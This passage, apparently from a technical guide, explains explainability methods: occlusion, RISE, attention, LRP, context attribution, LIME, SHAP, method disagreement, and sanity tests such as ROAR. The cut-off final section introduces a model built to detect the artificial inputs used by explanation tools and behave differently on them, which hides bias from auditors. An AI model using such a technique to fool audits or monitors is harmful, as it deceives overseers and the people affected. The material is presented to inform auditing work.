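Occlusion works poorly when the image contains redundant evidence. Suppose a network gives a swan a score of 1 if either its head or its wings are visible, and 0 otherwise. Covering just one of them leaves the network's score at 1, so occlusion assigns both an importance of 0. In the loan model, removing inputs one at a time overcounts instead. Removing the low income cuts the risk by 40 points and removing the missed payment cuts it by 30, but the total of 70 counts their 20 joint points twice.

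Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover random combinations of regions instead. They generate N masks M₁, …, M_N, multiply the image by each one, and run the model on the results. The score of pixel λ is

S(λ) ≈ 1/(E[M] × N) × Σ f(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ),

where E[M] is the average value of the mask. This is roughly the model's average output when the pixel stays visible. If each part of the swan picture has an even chance of staying visible, the head and the wings both score 1. A patch of water scores only 0.75, because a quarter of the masks that show it hide both the head and the wings. RISE therefore marks both parts of the swan, where occlusion marks neither.

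To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues switch the cells of a 7 by 7 grid on or off at random, enlarge the grid to image size with soft edges, and shift it by a random amount. Masking each pixel independently would require far more samples, and tiny speckles can disrupt a network's output. Even with the grid, they used 4,000 masks for one common image network and 8,000 for another, and some maps were still noisy. In one example, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

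All covering methods show the model pictures unlike those it was trained on. A grey square on a dog may lower the score because the training pictures had no such squares, regardless of what it hides. The shape of a region can also mislead the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a plain background may be mistaken for a balloon. Samek and colleagues mention filling the gap with plausible content from a generative model, which avoids the grey square but makes the result depend on what the generative model produces.

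| Method | Access needed | Typical cost for one image | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Noisy; zero where the score has levelled off |
| Smoothed gradient | Gradients | About 50 such passes | Can blur real detail; still fails on levelled-off scores |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 such passes | Depends on the reference input |
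| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients | 1 forward and part of 1 backward pass | Coarse; hides evidence against the class |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | One run per patch, often hundreds | Misses spare evidence; unnatural images |
| RISE | Outputs only | 4,000 to 8,000 runs | Slow; random noise; unnatural images |

These methods remain in use. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, includes RISE as suitable for any vision model because it needs no internal access. More recent work often searches for a small set of decisive regions. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide the image into regions and repeatedly choose the one whose removal pushes the model most towards a rival class, while checking that the chosen regions on their own still support the original class. With 50 regions, the first choice takes 50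 trials and the second takes 49, so the search is much slower than Grad-CAM. Chen, Chen and colleagues consider gradient-based explanations only weakly faithful, though they have an interest in the comparison because they developed an alternative. A later section covers how to test such claims.

### Why attention weights are disputed

Most of these methods also work on text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Integrated gradients can start from a reference in which those numbers are all zero. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed. They found that the network reasonably treated "how many" as evidence for a numeric answer, but also treated the name "charles" as evidence for a yes/no answer, presumably because of an accident of the training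 data.

The words in a language model's input can be coloured by their attention weights, but the resulting map may not show which words drove the output. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each token takes in information from other tokens, and attention weights that add up to 1 determine how much comes from each. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that these weights often had little correlation with gradient-based importance. They also found very different weights that led to the same prediction. For example, if two words both carry the value 3, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a weighted average of 3, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

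Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in 2019 that the existence of other possible explanations does not disqualify the one given by attention weights. They found that on some datasets a model with equal weights for all words did just as well, so attention could not have explained much there. On the remaining datasets, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they trained whole models to reach the same predictions with different weights, and the weights stayed closer to the originals than in Jain and Wallace's test. They also found that a simpler network performed better when they gave it the learned weights, which suggests that the weights contain information about the words.

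Removing words also gives mixed results. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that Serrano and Smith found words with the highest weights usually had more effect on the output than those with the lowest. But the pair often had to remove many highly weighted words before the decision changed. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that theory has not settled the debate.

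For large language models, the more practical objection is that attention is only part of the computation. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point about older networks, in which a word could also affect the output through the network's memory. A large transformer has many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, and between them are steps that transform each token separately. The weights of one layer show where information moved at that point, but not whether it affected the answer. Developers can still use attention to suggest which passages matter, if they test the suggestion. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does this for a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking how the predictions change.

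### Relevance propagation for transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, follows the whole computation backwards. It starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each one contributed, then repeats this until it reaches the input. In a simple version, a unit with activation a_i and weight w_ij to unit j receives

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) × R_j.

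In the toy concrete network, the predicted strength of 22 is a constant 10 plus 12 from the first unit. That unit adds 4 for cement and 1 for age, and subtracts a constant 1. If the rule ignores constants, cement receives four fifths of the 12, or 9.6, and age receives 2.4. The total stays at 12 from layer to layer. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) contrasts this conservation with gradients, which may shrink or explode in deep networks.

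Transformers contain operations that the original rules did not cover. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) identifies two: the multiplication of attention weights by the values they select, and the normalisation steps that rescale each token's numbers. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) supplies rules for both and has become a common choice. *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) applies it layer by layer to models such as LLaMA-3.1-8B.

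Explaining why a model wrote a wrong word often requires comparing it with the right one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) therefore propagates the difference between two tokens' scores. Words that raised both scores equally largely cancel out, leaving the text that favoured one token over the other. The paper uses AttnLRP, even though it does not strictly conserve relevance, because its results were more faithful than those of other methods.

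Recent work has also made propagation easier to run. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the propagation rules to the record of operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients, so developers do not need to rewrite the method for every new architecture. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach to trace an output back through a transformer in one forward and one backward pass, however many internal components the user wants to score. It reports better faithfulness than existing methods on standard benchmarks.

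All these methods need the model's weights, so users of a closed commercial model cannot apply them. LRP also breaks one of the axioms behind integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that always gave the same outputs, but LRP assigned their inputs different scores. Whether this is a defect depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer studying one network's internals may want the scores to reflect them, but an applicant affected by its output has little reason to care how the network computed it.

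### Attributing an answer to its context

People often give a language model documents and ask a question about them. Context attribution scores each passage for its contribution to the answer, and a high score can serve as a citation. *ContextCite* (2024) defines the contribution through the probability of the original response R, given the context C and the query Q. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. *SelfCite* (2025) sets out the procedure:

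1. Remove a random selection of sentences from the context.
2. Without generating a new answer, measure how probable the model now finds the original one.
3. Convert the probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and repeat with other random selections.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, with a penalty that sets small weights to zero. The weights that remain are the scores.

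LIME works in much the same way. Suppose a model answers "4 grams" to a question about the maximum dose in a leaflet. If the probability of that answer is 0.9 whenever the second sentence is present and 0.1 whenever it is missing, the log-odds are 2.2 and −2.2, and the sentence gets a score of 4.4. Every random selection requires one pass through the model, so a long context can take a lot of computation. The procedure needs the probability of a fixed response but not the model's weights, so it will not work with a service that returns only text.

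The same technique can attribute a final answer to parts of the reasoning that a model writes beforehand. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) calls this thought attribution.

Removal measures whether the answer depended on a passage rather than where the model got it, so the score can mislead when the model already knows the answer from training. If "4 grams" still has a probability of 0.85 without the second sentence, the score falls from 4.4 to about 0.5, even though the model may well have taken the answer from the leaflet. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses classifiers to detect whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When either source would have been enough, the classifiers attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Their performance fell when the right answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, but the result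 still suggests that removal can badly understate how much a model used a passage.

The usual quality measures do not resolve this. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two: whether removing the top-scoring passages makes the original response much less likely, and whether the scores predict the effects of other removals. Both judge the scores by what happens when text is removed. A user checking a citation is safest reading the passage, because a sentence can influence an answer without supporting it.

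### Choices that change the picture

Two developers can apply the same method to the same output and publish very different pictures, first because they can choose different target classes to explain. OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained models, includes an example in which a network gives a photograph a 43% chance of showing a Samoyed dog and a 39% chance of showing a crib. The toolkit draws a separate map for each class, and the two maps highlight different areas. A reader who saw only one map would not learn that the image also had strong evidence for the other class.

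In Grad-CAM and related methods, the choice of layer determines how fine and how meaningful the map is. Selvaraju and colleagues usually got the best-looking maps from the last convolutional layer. Maps from earlier layers, which respond to local details, were worse at locating the object. OpenVINO picks a layer automatically if the user doesn't name one, so a developer may publish a map without knowing which layer it came from.

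The reference input determines what the map can show. With a black reference, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero because it matches the reference. The map for a black ball on a white background would therefore omit the ball, even if the classifier recognised it correctly. With a white reference, the map can show the ball but not the background. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and for which the model's output is near zero. A black image and an image of random noise would both qualify, though they found that black gave cleaner edges. The choice of reference matters just as much for tabular data. If the reference for the loan model is an applicant with a low income and no missed payment, low income gets 0 points and the missed payment gets all 30.

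Smoothing methods such as noise, larger patches and soft masks make maps easier to read by averaging over nearby pixels or similar images. Too little smoothing leaves speckles, and too much spreads the colour over areas that may not matter. The best amount of noise varied from image to image, so a single setting for a whole product will suit some images better than others.

Colour is the last step and can undo careful work in the earlier ones. Smilkov and colleagues describe several decisions that matter:

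- Showing absolute values gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs, where a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a bright ball on a dark one produces positive ones. But it merges evidence for the class with evidence against it. For handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset, the sign was informative.
- A few pixels often have extreme values, and without a cap the rest of the map may look black. Capping values at the 99th percentile was enough to prevent this.
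- Multiplying the map by the image makes it look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from edges in the photograph itself.

Software often stretches each map's scores to fill the whole colour range. A map whose largest score is 0.01 then looks as vivid as one whose largest score is 0.9, and a reader would conclude that the evidence is equally strong. A fixed scale with a printed legend prevents this. The developer should also record the target, layer, reference input and amount of smoothing with each map, since an accident investigator who recomputes it with different settings may get a different picture.

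## Scoring the features of a table

To explain an output based on a table, a method needs a rule for turning the model's behaviour into one number per column. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, use different rules, and both can work from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

### LIME

Close to one input, even a complicated model may behave almost like a linear formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, based LIME on this idea. The software makes many altered versions of the input, runs the model f on each one, and fits a linear formula g to the outputs. Versions close to the original count for more. The fit minimises

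Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here D is the distance between the original input x and the altered version z, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A limit on the number of features keeps the formula short. The formula's coefficients are the scores.

For the refused applicant in the loan model, there are only four versions to try. The risk is 60 with both problems, 30 with only the low income, 20 with only the missed payment, and 10 with neither. Suppose each change to the applicant halves a version's weight. The best-fitting formula is then about

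1.1 + 33.3a + 23.3b,

so the low income scores 33.3 and the missed payment 23.3. If all four versions count equally, the scores are 30 and 20. In a very narrow neighbourhood they approach 40 and 30, which are the drops in risk from removing one problem at a time. A user who leaves σ at the software's default may not realise how much it affects the scores.

The formula also gives this applicant a risk of 57.8 instead of 60, because it has no term for the 20 points that the two problems add jointly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered versions and showing the result to the user. Computation was rarely an obstacle for tables even in 2016. A laptop took under three seconds to explain one output of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using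 5,000 altered versions.

### Shapley values

Removing one problem at a time counts the loan model's 20 joint points twice, but Shapley values avoid this. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, the features are the players and the output is the proceeds.

The calculation starts from a reference input and switches features to their real values one at a time. It records how much each switch changes the output, then averages over all possible orders. With an applicant who has neither problem as the reference, there are two orders:

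| Order | Low income adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Low income first | 20 (from 10 to 30) | 30 (from 30 to 60) |
| Missed payment first | 40 (from 20 to 60) | 10 (from 10 to 20) |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

The scores sum to 50, which is exactly how far the applicant's risk exceeds the reference risk of 10. For a set F of n features, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

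where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their real values and the rest come from the reference. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Four properties single out this formula:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the change in output, as in integrated gradients.
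- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything scores zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

The loan model shows why these conditions allow only one set of scores. Additivity allows its three terms to be scored separately. The missed payment is a dummy in the term 20a, so all 20 points go to low income. Likewise, the 10 points of 10b go to the missed payment. The two features are interchangeable in 20ab, so symmetry and completeness give them 10 points each. In total, low income scores 30 and the missed payment scores 20. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* outlines the general proof, which breaks any model into such terms in the same way.

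Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and derived the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. They point out that LIME's usual weights can break consistency or completeness. However, the proof assumes that v(S) is already defined, and the properties do not determine which reference to use. Dividing joint points equally is also a convention, since it is hard to say what fact about the loan model would make 10 and 10 more correct than 15 and 5.

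### How SHAP software calculates the scores

The number of feature combinations doubles with every added column. Twenty columns already have more than a million, so software usually has to approximate.

Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, fits a linear formula as LIME does but chooses the weights so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A version that keeps k of the n features has the weight

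(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. With ten features, a version that keeps one or nine of them counts 70 times as much as one that keeps five. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at the reference and at the real input. In the loan model, the formula must therefore give 10 and 60, and the best remaining fit is 10 + 30a + 20b. With many columns, the software fits the formula to a random sample of combinations, and the scores contain some noise.

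For decision trees, an algorithm can calculate the scores exactly. Many combinations of features lead to the same leaf, so the algorithm can process them in groups as it moves down the branches. Its running time grows with TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, applied it to a kidney disease dataset with 333 features and estimated that low-noise sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for the ordinary scores. An older shortcut uses only the order in which a tree checks its features, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) notes that it fails the consistency property.

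The tree software can also list joint effects separately. For the loan model, it would report 20 points for low income, 10 for the missed payment and 20 for the combination. An engineer would learn more from this than from the scores of 30 and 20, which could also come from a model with no joint term. But with 333 features there are 55,278 pairs, so someone has to decide which ones to show.

### How the reference changes the ranking

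SHAP usually measures contributions against an average over many people instead of a single reference applicant. Suppose half of all applicants have a low income and a fifth have missed a payment, and the two are independent. The average risk is

10 + 20 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.1 = 24.

If we first learn that the applicant has a low income, the expected risk rises from 24 to 36, and learning about the missed payment then raises it to 60. In the other order, the missed payment raises it from 24 to 40, and the low income then raises it to 60. Averaged over the two orders, low income contributes 16 and the missed payment contributes 20. The missed payment now ranks first, although the model and the applicant are unchanged.

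Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove a result that makes the reversal easier to see. When the software fills in missing features from randomly chosen people, the scores are simply the average of the scores against each person separately:

| Comparison applicant | Share of applicants | Risk | Low income scores | Missed payment scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 40% | 10 | 30 | 20 |
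| Low income only | 40% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Missed payment only | 10% | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Both problems | 10% | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 24 | 16 | 20 |

Half the comparison applicants also have a low income, so low income cannot explain why this applicant's risk differs from theirs. Researchers disagree about whether common values should lose credit in this way. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, find it sensible because a value far from its average does more to move the output away from the average. Merrick and Taly see it as an artefact of the data unless the user chose that comparison deliberately.

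Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the reference to suit the question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites social science research that supports this approach, because people usually explain an event by contrasting it with another. Merrick and Taly examined a model of loan defaults that scored a high-income borrower at 0.28, too high for approval. Compared with all applicants, the borrower's income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both comparisons, but a rejected borrower who saw only the first would think that income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio had played no part.

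A feature with large effects can also have a small average score if its positive and negative effects cancel out. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, but in more than 60% of the individual comparisons it had the largest score of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

### Correlated features

Columns in real tables are rarely independent. Suppose a 22-year-old applies for a loan and the software wants to hide how many years they have worked. It can fill the gap with the value of a randomly chosen applicant, which breaks the correlation between age and work experience. The model may then have to assess a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience. Or the software can draw the value from other applicants aged about 22, which respects the correlation. In symbols, the choice is between

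v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)] and v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The literature calls the first "interventional" or "marginal" and the second "conditional". Without correlations they are equal.

A calculation that respects correlations between features can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Merrick and Taly imagine a removals firm whose model gives every man a score of 1 and every woman 0, regardless of how well they lift. 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. A man who lifts well therefore scores 0.1 above the average. If the calculation includes his lifting ability first, the expected score rises to 1, because all good lifters are men, and his sex adds nothing. In the other order, his sex gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each feature 0.05, so someone checking for discrimination would wrongly conclude that the model rewards lifting as much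 as being male. Breaking the correlation gives the correct answer, 0.1 for sex and 0 for lifting.

Janzing and colleagues argue for breaking correlations because a feature score should describe what the model does with its inputs. They propose measuring this by setting some inputs and leaving the distribution of the others unchanged. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional distributions and used interventional ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the definition itself should use interventional distributions.

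Breaking correlations also has a drawback, because the scores then depend partly on the model's outputs for people who could not exist, and nothing in its training made those outputs sensible. Respecting correlations avoids such inputs, but requires estimating how all the features relate, which is difficult in a large table. The interventional version is better for an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses sex, while the conditional version suits an analyst who wants to know what a person's sex reveals about their likely score, directly or through other features. The user has to check which version the software provides. The 2019 tree software followed the training data down the branches by default, with the option of treating features as independent, and Janzing and colleagues report that its developers later changed this. Correlated inputs are still difficult for current methods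 in engineering, according to Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*.

### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods that score features. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Twenty-four thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers from different methods. They cared more about whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order, and whether each feature raised or lowered the output in all of them.

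Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. One test used a neural network trained to reproduce the risk labels of COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods agreed better on which features belonged in the top five, but any two lists of five from seven features must share at least three. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and more still on news articles, where each word was a feature.

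Some of this disagreement arises because the methods calculate different things. For the loan applicant, plain gradients give 40 and 30, while Shapley values give 30 and 20 or 16 and 20, all calculated correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that a disagreement is evidence about the model only if both methods use the same reference and treat missing features the same way. The results show that an engineer who switches methods will often get a different list, but they cannot show how many of the explanations were wrong, because the six methods did not meet this condition.

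In a separate survey, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and could choose one or say that it depended. They picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and could lead an engineer to discard an explanation that exposes a fault.

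Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more. This would spare engineers some confusion, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

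### Scores that change between runs

Repeating the same method on the same model and applicant can also change the result. Software often estimates the population average from about 100 rows of data, and a different 100 rows give different scores. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows this for an applicant whom a model confidently refused credit. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

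That example is extreme for its dataset, where the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs or more. On a larger credit dataset with ten features, the same type of neural network gave much less stable results, and the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A better way of choosing the 100 rows reduced this to 32.0%. The scores changed little between runs, but many features had similar scores, so small changes altered the order. Summarising the data with a few typical rows made the runs more alike, but the top three features often differed from those based on the full data.

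Hwang and colleagues recommend doing several runs and reporting how much the results vary. Merrick and Taly's comparisons with individual people also give a margin of error. With 100 comparison hours, the hour of the day in the bicycle model scored −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With all the test data, the interval narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1. A lender could use such intervals to avoid ranking two reasons whose order is uncertain.

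Exact calculation removes sampling noise from the scores for tree models, but retraining a model can still change its scores. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared models that use 47 features to predict how goods travel. It measured the overlap between two lists of the five highest-scoring features by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. After retraining, the overlap averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree model but 0.38 for a neural network. Between different types of model it averaged 0.44, although their accuracies differed by less than four percentage points.

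Correlation makes this worse, because if two columns carry nearly the same information, chance in training can decide which one the model relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable across 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. It also offers a proof that such instability is unavoidable for some rankings. In its tests on artificial data, a consensus over about 25 models reduced the variation in scores to around 1%. An engineer who wants to know which features generally predict default can use such a consensus, but a refused applicant needs the scores of the model that made the decision, which may differ from the consensus.

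## Testing whether importance scores reflect the model

Two methods can give different scores because they measure different things, or because one method's scores have little to do with the model. No known correct scores exist for comparison, so the tests below check for effects we would expect if the scores were accurate. Results vary between tasks, so it makes sense to run the tests on the developer's own model and data, starting with the least demanding.

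### Randomising the weights or labels

If scores reflect what a model has learned, they should change when someone replaces its learned weights with random numbers. Suppose a developer changes the loan model's weights from 20, 10 and 20 points to 3, −15 and 8. The refused applicant's Shapley values then change from 30 and 20 to 7 and −11. A method that still gave 30 and 20 could not be using the model's weights.

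In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of image networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. This method is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

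For integrated gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by the image. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, so the rank correlation with the original map, when it included signs, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A developer who looked only at absolute values could easily mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

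In a second version of the test, the developer shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a network until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. If the map for a CT scan stays the same when the diagnoses are random, it can't explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses. This version requires a full training run, whereas randomising weights takes almost no time.

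Passing either version is weak evidence, because a map of pure noise changes every time and would also pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that uncorrelated noise gets a nearly ideal result on a common measure of map similarity. They also argue that an accurate map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them cannot make the output depend on it. Many image networks also have connections that copy activations past a layer, so randomising that layer may barely affect the output.

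Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, and not to rank the methods that pass. Several of them helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which does poorly in such rankings, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their point about noise is still valid.

Failing the test is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on this task.

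Researchers still use the test, but sometimes conclude more from it than it shows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps changed a lot when the model's weights were randomized, and concluded that the highlighted regions were what the model sees. The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they highlight the right regions.

### Deleting or inserting the top-ranked parts

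A deletion test removes the parts of an input from the highest score to the lowest and runs the model after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred input and adds the parts in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. A method fails if its ranking does no better than a random order.

Binder and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 photographs, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain and integrated gradients. In the randomisation test, guided backpropagation had ranked below both gradient methods, so a developer who relied on only one test could choose a method that does badly on the other.

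The result also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. In the loan model, changing low income to "no" cuts the applicant's risk from 60 to 20, while changing the missed payment to "no" cuts it only to 30, so a ranking with low income first scores higher. If the software instead fills the gap with values from randomly chosen applicants, removing low income leaves an average risk of 40 and removing the missed payment leaves 36, so a ranking with the missed payment first scores higher. In both cases, the higher-scoring ranking is the Shapley ranking that uses the same reference as the test. A method can therefore do well partly because it shares the test's assumptions.

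Deletion also shares a more serious problem with the covering methods, because the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a network's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached about 64%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, and the original network failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

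Removing features without retraining the model can make a terrible ranking look good. Hooker and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as they removed the useless features.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to remove and retrain, or ROAR:

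1. Score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the result with that of a network trained after removing the same share of pixels at random.

If the scores are good, removing the features they rank highest should lower the new network's accuracy much more than removing features at random. On the artificial dataset, this test identified the worst ranking, because accuracy did not fall until the first informative features were removed.

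On three large collections of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, and no better than an edge detector. Ordinary smoothed gradients also did worse than random removal, but two variants did far better. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other measures how much they vary. The test takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

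However, the test evaluates retrained networks, not the original one that the scores describe. Suppose a lender's model uses income but not rent, although the two carry almost the same information. Accurate scores would rank income first. But if income is removed, a new model can learn from rent instead and be almost as accurate as the original. The scores would then fail the test even though they describe the original model correctly. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore interprets ROAR as a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset, while deletion without retraining tests the particular model.

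The shape of the deleted area matters too. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% accurate when they formed a randomly placed rectangle of the same area. Neither method used information about a model, but the rectangle could hide a whole bird, while removing scattered pixels left its outline visible.

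A developer can therefore improve a method's result just by blurring its maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Song and colleagues nevertheless found that it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce distortions from the removal itself. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect, with its own maps doing slightly worse than Grad-CAM's until they were smoothed.

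The two variants that did well for Hooker and colleagues tended to remove whole objects, which may explain part of their advantage. Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommend also reporting how blurry the maps are.

### Building a model with a known cue

A developer can avoid some of these problems by building a model that relies on a known feature. They could, for example, add a small tag to some X-rays, label every tagged image as pneumonia, and train a network on the result. They would then need to check that the network uses the tag by adding it to healthy images and seeing whether the pneumonia score rises. If it does, a good importance map should highlight the tag.

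A map fails if it misses the tag. It also fails if it highlights the tag just as strongly for a network trained without the tag, because the method may just be highlighting sharp edges. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compared a network trained on the task with an untrained one, using pictures of several objects. The trained network's maps highlighted only the object that determined the label, which was an espresso in one example. The untrained network's maps also highlighted other parts of the picture.

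It's best to decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model of how people allocate humanitarian aid, tested on an artificial population whose preferences the researchers had chosen. Before training, they required that the model's ranking of seven criteria have a rank correlation of at least 0.85 with the true ranking, and that the top three match exactly. Their test checks whether a readable model recovered the chosen preferences, but the same approach would work for importance scores.

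Passing the test shows that a method can find this kind of cue. Because a tag is small and has an effect on its own, a method that finds it may still miss a dependence on overall brightness or on a combination of distant regions. Developers should plant cues that resemble the faults they are worried about.

### Models that hide their bias

All these tests assume that the developer is trying to get accurate scores. A lender that wants to hide discrimination could build a model to mislead the explanation method. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because they run the model on artificial inputs, which are often easy to distinguish from real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this with a model e that switches between two others:

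e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if it looks artificial.

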